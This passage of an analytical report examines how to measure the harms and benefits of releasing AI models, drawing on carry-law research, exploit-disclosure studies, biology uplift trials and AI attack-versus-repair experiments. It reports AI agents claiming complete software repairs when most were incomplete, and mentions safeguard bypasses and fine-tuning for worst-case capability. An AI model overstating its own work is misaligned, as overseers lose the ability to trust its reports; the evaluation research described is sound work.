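State A's law raises crime by 2 in period 2 and by 6 in period 3, perhaps because more people get permits each year. State B's law raises crime by 2 in period 3. Comparing B with State C, where crime did not change, gives the correct effect, 2 − 0 = 2. But the regression also compares B with A, because A's law did not change between periods 2 and 3. A's crime rate rose by 4 over that time, so this comparison gives 2 − 4 = −2, which makes B's law appear to have reduced crime.

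If the data covered only A and B, the regression would average this −2 with the valid comparison from period 2, when A's rate rose by 2 and B's did not change, giving an estimated effect of zero. Adding C raises the estimate to 2, which is still well below the true average of (2 + 6 + 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3.

The error would disappear if the law had its full effect immediately, since A's crime rate would then have stayed at 52. If carry laws instead reduced crime by more each year, the same comparison would make them look harmful. Many of the older estimates could therefore be wrong even if the researchers measured everything correctly, though the flaw doesn't show which side was right. It is a serious concern for carry laws in particular because the number of permit holders usually keeps growing after a state adopts one.

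Newer methods compare an adopting state only with states that have not yet adopted the law or never will. This avoids the error of using states that already have the law as comparisons, but it leaves fewer states to compare with. The last holdouts included California, New York, New Jersey and Massachusetts, where crime rose and fell most sharply around the crack epidemic. Relying more heavily on these states makes the estimates depend even more on whether researchers can account for those swings in crime.

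VerBruggen tried several of the newer methods on state data from 1981 to 2019. With control variables included, none of them found a significant effect on homicide or violent crime, and the estimates went in both directions. Without controls, most were still insignificant, but two methods showed violent crime rising. VerBruggen calls this an illustration rather than a formal study, and it shows that the newer methods still leave researchers with plenty of choices. (Others have responded by averaging many models or by reporting bounds instead of a single figure.)

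### Recent findings

Null results remain common. Adams and Kim (2023) examined homicide in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1980 to 2018. They selected control variables by a set procedure, which limited their freedom to choose ones that favored a particular result, and checked their results with a form of synthetic control. They found no statistically significant relationship between homicide and either right-to-carry or permitless carry laws.

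VerBruggen also argues more broadly that any effect must be fairly small. Homicide rates in groups of states that adopted carry laws in different decades followed roughly parallel paths, with no obvious break when each group changed its laws. VerBruggen doubts the findings on violent crime partly because police record homicides much more reliably than assaults. It would also be odd for carry laws to increase violent crime but not homicide, since guns are supposed to make violence deadlier.

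An effect too small to detect may still involve many deaths. RAND's researchers have estimated that after a right-to-carry law takes effect, the total homicide rate is between 3% lower and 6% higher than it would otherwise have been. In states that together have 10,000 homicides a year, that range is equivalent to between 300 fewer deaths and 600 more. Because this is an 80% interval, there is a substantial chance that the true effect lies outside it. An increase in assaults could be easier to detect than the same percentage increase in homicides, because assaults are far more common.

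VerBruggen describes two 2022 studies that did find harm. Donohue and other coauthors found that in large cities under right-to-carry laws, violent gun crime rose, thieves stole many more guns, and police solved a smaller share of violent crimes. Moody and Lott dispute the last two findings, according to the NRA's *Crime Prevention Research Center* (2024). Mitchell Doucette and colleagues found about 10% more gun assaults, but no significant increase where states denied permits to people convicted of violent misdemeanors. They also found 9% more homicides committed without guns. A carry law seems unlikely to increase stabbings, so something else may have been making those states more violent.

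RAND has graded this research since 2018, when *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) found that surprisingly few gun policies had been rigorously studied. In the edition VerBruggen quotes, from before 2023, RAND rated the evidence that right-to-carry laws increase violent crime as "limited" and called their effect on homicide uncertain. Two studies had found a significant increase in violent crime, and three had found no clear effect. In the third edition, published in January 2023, RAND gave its highest rating to the finding that these laws increase gun homicides.

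The fifth edition of RAND's review, from January 2026, covers 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. With it, RAND announced a stronger conclusion about permits to buy guns, not permits to carry them. RAND's ratings depend on how many sound studies find an effect in the same direction. But studies of carry laws use much of the same crime data and many of the same comparison states, so three that agree are weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be.

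Twenty-nine states have gone further and passed permitless carry laws. *Jumping the Gun* (2026), a study by Susan Parker of Northwestern University, estimates that in the eleven states that did so between 2015 and 2019, violent crime rose by 7% and aggravated assaults with guns by 12% in the year after adoption.

Parker's slides, also titled *Jumping the Gun* (2025), explain the study's design. It uses monthly reports from local police agencies, from 24 months before each law to 12 months after it. Parker compares agencies in states that adopted a law with agencies in states that did not, then combines the comparisons in a "stacked" analysis. This is one way to avoid the error in the example of states A and B.

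Some details suggest that the laws caused the increase. Parker's *Guns in Public* reports that gun assaults in public places rose by about 15%, while assaults without guns did not change significantly. A general rise in violence would probably have affected both. Arrests for weapons offenses fell by more than 20%, partly because some carrying had become legal and perhaps also because police found it harder to tell who was carrying illegally.

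The timing is harder to interpret. Gun assaults began to rise after legislatures passed the laws but before the laws took effect. Parker attributes this to gun owners carrying more as soon as they heard that the laws had passed, but violence might have been rising in those states for some other reason. For the latest adopters, the follow-up year runs into 2020, when gun violence rose sharply across the country, so the result depends on the comparison states having had a similar surge.

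Parker notes that the eleven states are less urban and less violent than average, and that the effects may differ in Texas, Florida and Ohio, which dropped their permit requirements later. Most of the eleven states already gave a permit to anyone who qualified, so the study measures the effect of removing the background check, the fee and any required training, which is different from the effect Lott and Mustard studied.

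### What the better methods settled

The strongest early predictions on both sides have failed. Ayres and Donohue credited Lott and Mustard with establishing that carry laws did not cause the "massive bloodbath" that some opponents had feared. But studies with longer data and better comparisons have not reproduced the large reductions in crime that Lott and Mustard reported, and studies now rarely find any reduction at all. Most studies that find a clear effect now find an increase in violence, especially gun assaults.

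The effect on homicide is less certain, and it matters most to any net figure because a murder does much more harm than an assault. The evidence leans toward an increase, but recent estimates still include no effect and a small decrease. Researchers also can't say with confidence how much of the harm comes from permit holders, stolen guns or changes in policing. A legislature would need to know this to choose between stricter training, rules about guns left in cars and help for the police.

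More years of data may not settle these questions. In *Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not require people to show a special need before carrying a gun. Researchers can still compare stricter permit rules with looser ones, but there are now no states without a right to carry to include in the comparison.

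## Whether past releases can be studied in the same way

Researchers could study carry laws by comparing states that changed them in different years. They can't do this for open-weight models, because a release reaches every country at once and leaves no unaffected place for comparison.

Comparing dates instead of places doesn't help much. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 followed in August. If break-ins rose in September, any of the three could be the cause, because attackers may need weeks to put a new model to use. Two models released eight weeks apart may also differ greatly in what they can do, unlike two carry laws, which do roughly the same thing even when passed eight years apart.

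A company that runs a closed tool can create the missing comparison by giving some users access before others. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it gave Australians full access. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used that gap for a difference-in-differences analysis. It found that people with access used AI to write more than half of their petitions, and that this changed the texts but not the outcomes. A developer of open weights could do something similar only before publishing them, by opening its own service to some countries first.

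### What variation remains

Few published studies use natural experiments to measure the effects of access to AI models, and most of those look at grades, petitions or programmers' output. None appears to have used a real comparison group to estimate how many people an open-weight release harmed or protected.

One possible design uses differences in exposure. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses where students could easily hand their work to ChatGPT with courses where they could not, before and after its release in November 2022. A study of fraud could likewise compare languages that a new open model writes well with languages it writes badly, and a study of hacking could compare industries whose software the model handles well or badly. Hardware also limits who can use a model. According to Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026),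 in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the image generator SDXL needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and the video generator Wan2.1 needs 24, which many people's computers don't have. (They can rent a bigger one, which would blur the comparison.)

Such designs measure only the difference between the groups. Suppose there are 100 frauds a month in each of two languages, and a new model raises the number to 130 in one and 120 in the other. The comparison gives an effect of 10 frauds a month, although the model caused 50. If criminals instead switch from one language to the other, the comparison will show a large effect even though the total hasn't changed.

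Removing a model from a hosting site may not reverse its release, because users can upload copies elsewhere. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that users moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some stayed up there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. If a study found no fall in fake images after the ban, that wouldn't show that the models were harmless, because their continued availability might explain the result.

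*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found a drastic increase in deepfake models on the two sites in August 2024, the month the open image model Flux was released. The timing suggests the release may have contributed, and many of the new models were built on Flux or its rival Stable Diffusion. But the study had no comparison group, and a count of models doesn't measure the number of victims.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

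When one country blocks an AI system, researchers can compare that country with others where the system stayed available. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month. Two teams have used the block to study programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub and have reached three different answers.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that, among users who listed an employer or other organization, finished software releases in Italy fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. On an average day only 2.4% of these users released anything, and broader measures of their work showed no significant change.

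The same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to fix its mistakes.

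In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, including all four weeks of the block, and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. They argue that a few days is too short to study software development, which happens in cycles of design, testing and feedback. That is a fair point, but a longer window also gives other events more time to affect only one of the countries.

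All three analyses estimate the effect of losing one tool while others remained. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and more of them began using software that hides a user's location. A block on an open-weight model would be weaker still, since people who already had a copy could keep using it.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using two new closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. According to the company, this method had exposed only minor, already known flaws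 that other public models could also find.

According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), selected American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, the government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable 5 was open to the public again by July 1.

This event is attractive to researchers because users didn't choose the dates and access went off and came back within three weeks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, but never Fable. The outcome was the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within seven days. Access to Fable raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

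Hua's result may depend more on the outcome measured than on the model. Projects had already accepted 92.7% of the Fable users' changes before Fable came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the person who proposed the change also accepted it 95% of the time. Users also had only three days with Fable before the order. They replaced it within a day, mostly with Opus 4.8, and named Fable in only 27% of their changes after it returned.

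Nobody seems to have used the withdrawal to study harm, and such a study would be difficult. If there are usually 100 serious break-ins in 19 days, the number will often vary between 80 and 120 by chance, so the withdrawal would have to prevent more than a fifth of them for the effect to stand out. Attackers may also have lost little from the withdrawal, because Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and only selected partners had access to Mythos. They could also switch to other models.

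The event is evidence only about closed models, because Anthropic could not have switched off weights that people had already downloaded. A withdrawal can therefore help estimate what a closed model adds while other models are available, but not what would have happened if the same model had been open.

### Software flaws with and without public exploit code

Computer security has better comparison groups. Researchers who find a flaw in a program sometimes publish exploit code, which shows how to attack the program, and sometimes disclose nothing until the program's owner has patched the flaw. Thousands of flaws become public every year, so a researcher can compare flaws that had exploit code or details published with flaws that did not.

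*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, by Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to break in counts as an attack. The honeypots recorded attacks on 328 flaws during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. To estimate the effect of disclosure, the paper compared how attacks changed for published but unpatched flaws and for flaws that were still secret. Disclosure appeared to add 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a known flaw appeared to remove 0.48.

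The table behind these figures appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the table lists this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect of disclosure drops from 0.74 to about 0.25, and the benefit of patching disappears. In a separate regression that allows for lasting differences between flaws, the paper estimates the effect of disclosure at 0.11 and finds more attacks after a patch. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few weeks of heavy attacks could strongly affect any of these estimates.

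A patch can also reveal to attackers where the flaw is. When a patch came out at the same time as the news of a flaw, the first attack came 16 days later on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch.

Disclosure also has a protective effect, because it puts pressure on software companies to patch flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) found that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch a flaw, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. A net estimate would have to weigh those 29 days against the extra attacks that came before the patch.

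The choice of outcome matters here as much as it does with guns. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared security flaws that became public in full with flaws whose details were at first limited. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. Counting only attacks would therefore miss the harm that appears when counting the organizations attacked.

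Later studies had far more data. The security company Kenna and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analyzed 473 exploited flaws and found that attackers got a 47-day head start when exploit code came out before the patch. But Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* noted that published code might only have helped defenders notice attacks that were happening anyway.

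The next volume, Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021), tested that explanation on almost 60,000 flaws. If detection alone explained the pattern, attacks should have shown up as soon as security products could recognize them, but less than 0.2% of recorded attack activity came on that first day. The head start had grown to 98 days. Publishing code early didn't speed up repairs. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws with early published code and 53 days to fix the others. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had almost 15 times as much attack activity.

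Kenna's claim that it "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the earlier attacks goes too far, because people don't choose at random which flaws to write code for. Suppose 100 tempting flaws attract 30 attacks each and 100 dull ones attract two each, whether or not anyone publishes code. If researchers publish code for 80 of the tempting flaws and 20 of the dull ones, flaws with code will average 24.4 attacks and the rest 7.6, a ratio of more than three even though publication had no effect. Criminals may also use a flaw first, which prompts somebody to publish the code before a patch exists. When Kenna compared only flaws that let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, the ratio rose to almost 30, so this one difference between flaws doesn't explain the gap in attacks. But flaws within that group also vary in how tempting they are. Kenna, which commissioned the study, sells help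 with deciding which flaws to fix first.

These studies indicate that publishing working exploit code before a patch probably helps attackers, but they don't establish by how much. They are weaker evidence about the effects of publishing a model. Exploit code covers one flaw, so researchers can compare that flaw with others. A capable model may help people attack thousands of flaws for which nobody has published code, which would make those flaws a poor comparison group.

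### Offensive tools and the comparison with guns

Security professionals also publish general tools for breaking into systems, which companies use to test their defenses. In December 2019 they argued on Twitter about whether this does more harm than good. Richard Bejtlich asked why the developers of one tool, Empire, continued to improve it when they expected criminals and spies to keep using it. Amit Serper answered that defenders improve by facing realistic attacks, and that without Empire, attackers would build something unknown. Andrew Thompson accepted that the tools were useful but not that the public internet was the best way to share them.

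Miessler (2019), in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, asked how one person could favor both gun control and the release of offensive security tools. He answered that a weapon's effect depends on where it goes. He thought a concealed-carry law might greatly reduce gun crime in a town where robbers know their victims are unarmed, but that beyond some point more guns would mean more accidents and more fights that end in shootings. For security tools, he asked whether the people attacked can learn from the experience. If most can't, releasing more tools may be like "dropping off guns in a bad neighborhood". He cited a survey, raised by Bejtlich, in which 35% of organizations with a chief information officer had no security staff.

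Miessler leaned toward releasing more tools wherever defenders could improve, and was willing to discuss controls where improvement was impossible or pointless. This test is useful because researchers can measure whether organizations fix their weaknesses after a tool comes out. The gun comparison is also weaker because a homeowner who scares off a burglar with a gun is just as exposed the next night, while a company that uses a tool to find and repair a flaw has removed it for good.

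### Why security's rules may not fit AI

In 2019, OpenAI borrowed the language of this older dispute when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 and called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students who copied GPT-2 and published their version criticized OpenAI's delay of several months by comparing it with the month or so that is common for software flaws.

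Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned both sides against assuming that rules for software flaws suit AI. A patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Other fields are less fortunate. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that decide whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more:

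| Factor | Question to ask | Favors publication when |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without publication | Who would get the knowledge anyway? | Attackers would, but defenders wouldn't |
| Ability to use it | Who can understand and apply it, and what else do they need? | Defenders can use it, but attackers lack something essential |
| Work on defenses | How many more people will look for a solution? | Many will |
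| Available solutions | Is there an effective defense? | A small change removes the weakness |
| Spread of the solution | How hard is it to protect everyone? | One owner can update every user |

The attackers who gain most from a release are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Releasing weights, in particular, helps people who could run a model but couldn't afford to train one. Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This avoids the problem of small steps adding up, but it doesn't estimate the effect of a single release.

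They concluded tentatively that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that no patch can change. Criminals had, for example, used a synthetic voice to imitate a chief executive on the telephone.

That reason is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because owners can patch what it finds. But the speed of patching varies widely by product. In Kenna's data, organizations took about 22 days to close half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products and about 900 days for those in Linux and SAP. The same model could therefore help defenders of quickly patched products and attackers of slowly patched ones.

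Zuckerberg has instead compared open models to the operating system Linux, which many volunteers inspect and improve. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) accept in *Open-Access AI* that outsiders can find faults in an open-weight model, but argue that without the training data they often can't trace a fault to its cause or repair it properly, as they could in ordinary open-source code.

### A study that researchers could run

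A study of GLM-5.3, whose weights Zhipu published in August 2026, could compare software packages, because patches spread unevenly and the model may be much better at finding flaws in some packages than in others.

Testers would first give GLM-5.3 and earlier open models the same 400 widely used packages, each with known flaws too recent to have been in any model's training data. If the best earlier model finds 20% of a package's flaws and GLM-5.3 finds 50%, the gain is 30 percentage points. The half of the packages with the largest gains would be the exposed group, and the rest the less exposed group. Researchers would match the groups on popularity, speed of patching and how well closed models already find their flaws. If they didn't match on closed models' performance, they might blame GLM-5.3 for attacks that closed models made possible.

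Researchers would count confirmed break-ins through each package at a fixed set of organizations. Honeypots alone would miss the protective effect, because nobody patches them. The baseline would run from August 2025 to July 2026, and the main comparison would cover September and October 2026, leaving out August 2026. Two months is short, but a longer comparison would include the effects of more new models. Researchers could follow the packages for longer to estimate separately the combined effect of GLM-5.3 and its successors. They should also publish the ranking of packages before anyone looks at the break-ins, and check that break-ins in the two groups followed parallel trends during the baseline year.

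If both groups had 1,000 break-ins a month in the baseline year, possible results would include:

| Exposed packages, per month | Less exposed packages, per month | Estimated effect | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 1,100 | +200 | The view that open release helps defenders more |
| 950 | 1,100 | −150 | The prediction that it would cause a wave of attacks |
| 1,110 | 1,100 | +10 | Predictions of a large effect in either direction |

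With these numbers, chance alone could move the estimate by about 70 break-ins a month either way, and by more if one criminal group was behind many of them. An estimate of 10 extra break-ins a month, with a margin of error of 300, would not be evidence against anyone's position. The design would also miss any effect that both groups share. If GLM-5.3 caused 200 extra break-ins a month in each group, the estimated effect would be zero, so a null result could refute only the claim that attacks rose most where the model had improved most.

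## Testing models before release

Any study of break-ins after a release, such as a comparison of software packages for GLM-5.3, comes too late to influence the decision to publish the weights. But AI developers can run experiments before release. Firearm researchers have to compare people who chose to buy guns with people who didn't, because no ethics board would let them give guns to a random half of a town's households and count the deaths.

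In a randomized uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group gets the model, and the other has only ordinary resources, usually the internet. Anthropic chose the internet for its own trials as the most easily accessible alternative. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average even in ways that nobody has measured, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" can mean a gain in either harmful or beneficial abilities.

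### Trials in biology

Trials that RAND and OpenAI published in early 2024 found that AI models gave no significant advantage over the internet, but the models tested were from 2023. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked for eight weeks without an instructor or written procedures, attempting tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

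Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate.

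Partial progress is more informative because more people achieved it. In the cell-culture task, 69% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the group with models also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a twofold one.

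Forecasters had expected more uplift. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result. METR (2026), which tests AI models and had a researcher on the trial, writes that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several people lowered their risk estimates.

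Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, caused beginners to fail. Some people had blamed only the lack of skill, which they believed no chatbot could remedy. In one task, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces on a computer before assembling them in the lab. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group who requested the correct pieces, 12 of whom went on to succeed. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

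The 41% may be too optimistic for the others, since people who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been more careful in the lab. But in the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well show a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, arguing that inexperience in the lab is a poor safeguard because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills.

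Models help novices much more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Only ten people took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned at random. Still, chance is unlikely to explain an effect this large. The contrast with the laboratory trial makes sense, because a novice can copy a correct answer from a model but still has to carry out an experiment.

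In a larger trial, Amazon tested whether an unreleased model helps non-experts plan an attack (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The trial had 527 participants, about 140 of them in the biology part. Some wrote plans with the internet alone, some wrote them with the model, and a third group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had contributed to. Amazon counted the benefit as "material" only if a rating rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale, for both new and revised plans. Only plans for radiological attacks met this standard. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

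Finding no material uplift in biology doesn't mean that the model had no effect there. By the lowest of their average ratings, experts gave the model-assisted biology plans a 7% chance of getting as far as releasing the agent. If plans made without the model had rated 1%, the model would have multiplied the chance by seven, but a rise of six percentage points would still have fallen short of the threshold. (The ratings are also only informed guesses, since nobody could carry out the plans.)

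The internet may be the wrong baseline for a developer about to publish a model's weights, because attackers can already download other capable models. In November 2026, Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, and compared it with 12 other open models. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. Beam scored highest, by a fraction of a point. Reflection AI also ran a human trial with Kimi K3 as the baseline and ten people in each group. Most participants scored zero, so the trial can't show whether Beam adds little or the task was too hard.

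A trial with a more suitable task could measure how much more a new model helps people than an older one does. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot on AI research rather than biology, randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A developer could use the same design to compare its unreleased model with the best open one.

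Time is a bigger obstacle to large trials than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, less than some written biology tests cost to develop, but says the trial took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the lab. METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are reliable, and tightening safeguards afterward if a trial finds a problem. As METR points out, this works only for releases a developer can reverse, so an open-weight developer would have to finish the trial before releasing the model.

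### OpenAI's worst-case test

Trial volunteers normally use a model as its developer supplies it, but anyone can modify an open-weight model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate the most harm others could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) made versions of the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared them with other open models and leading closed ones.

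Even these versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the "High" risk level in OpenAI's safety policy for both fields. Gpt-oss extended what open models could already do in biology only slightly, if at all. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from releasing it was limited.

The comparison with o3 was reassuring because o3 was below the danger threshold, so any weaker model was too. That reasoning is now harder to use. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. An open model weaker than one of these closed models could still be dangerous, and users could remove its safeguards.

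The baseline of other open models has also changed. It now includes gpt-oss, one of the 12 models Reflection AI used to judge Beam, so a developer today could get the same result for a far more capable model.

OpenAI's general approach is still useful, since a test of the unmodified model would show only what careless attackers can do. But it can't establish the worst case, because OpenAI's staff, though probably more skilled than most attackers, had limited time, while other people can work on published weights for years. METR notes that outsiders may need months to build the tools that make a new model more useful. The phrase "net new harm" is also misleading here, because the study measured dangerous abilities without subtracting the harm that defenders might prevent with the model.

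### Attack against repair

A few experiments test both attack and defense. *Cybersecurity AI*, by Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), used capture the flag, a hacking contest. In each of 23 matches, two teams of AI agents had 15 minutes to protect their own computer and break into the other team's identical one. Both teams used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, and attackers got in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference.

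Repairing one flaw isn't much of a success if a second one lets the attacker in, or if the repair shuts down the service it was supposed to protect. Defenders made a repair and kept the service fully available only 23.9% of the time, and they also kept out every intruder in just 15.2% of cases. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. With 46 teams, however, a real advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected. (Some of the researchers work for the company behind the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such tools.)

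*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on software flaws whose details were not public, so the models couldn't look up the answers. The researchers gave AI agents paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and one to repair it, in five software environments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average repair score exceeded the average attack score in two environments, by 0.17 and 0.06, and the attack score was higher in the other three, by 0.19, 0.33 and 0.52. The environments are not a representative sample of software, because the researchers chose programs they knew well enough to check. Equal attack and repair scores also don't necessarily represent equal achievements.

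In this comparison of seven systems on a small set of tasks, the one using the open model GLM-5.3 had an average attack score of 0.59, almost the same as the 0.60 for Anthropic's Opus 5, the best attacker among the closed models. The GLM-5.3 system also had the highest average repair score, 0.32, though it was still better at attacking than at repairing.

The study also compared three closed models on 209 flaws that were already public:

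| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Repaired minus exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −23 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −47 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +14 |

Two of the models exploited more flaws than they repaired. The third repaired slightly more than it exploited, but the difference could be due to chance. The difference also arose because the third model was worse at exploiting flaws, since it repaired three fewer than GPT-5.5 and exploited 40 fewer.

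The effect of releasing a model depends on how much it adds for attackers and for defenders, which the last column doesn't show. If everyone already had GPT-5.3-Codex, releasing GPT-5.5 would let attackers exploit 40 more of these flaws and defenders repair three more. The upgrade would help attackers more on this test even if GPT-5.5 had repaired more flaws than it exploited. It may not favor attackers elsewhere, because the older model had already repaired 84% of these flaws, which left little room for improvement in repairs.

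Many of the repairs were also incomplete. Heldt and colleagues found that a different attack still worked in 92 (18%) of the 524 intervals in which a defending agent's software had stopped the original attack. The intervals have overlapping histories and include unfinished work, so 18% is not a failure rate for finished repairs. In a separate check of the tasks with nonpublic flaws, agents reported a complete repair 12 times, but nine of those repairs did not get full marks. A company that accepted such reports without testing the repairs would wrongly believe it was safe.

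### From a test score to harm

Heldt and colleagues point out that their scores measure what AI agents do alone, not how much the agents improve people's performance. The scores can overstate or understate that improvement. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so some novices did not use the models' full ability. An expert who can spot a model's mistakes might do better with it than either could alone. METR considers trials with experts essential, but much harder to run than trials with novices.

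To profit from exploiting a software flaw, a criminal group may also have to find a victim who uses the software, avoid detection, and collect a ransom. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of exploiting a flaw from 20% to 80%, and the group has a 5% chance of completing the other steps. The 60-point gain on the test then raises the group's overall chance of success by three percentage points, from 1% to 4%, though the expected number of successful attacks still quadruples. If the model also helps with the other steps, the increase will be larger, and a test of exploitation alone won't measure the difference.

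Defenders lose some of their advantage in the same way, because a repair protects only the people who install it. GPT-5.5 repaired 85% of the public flaws in the test. If 40% of users install each repair before an attack, the repairs protect 0.85 × 0.40 = 34% of the users at risk. The share would be much lower for products that organizations patch slowly.

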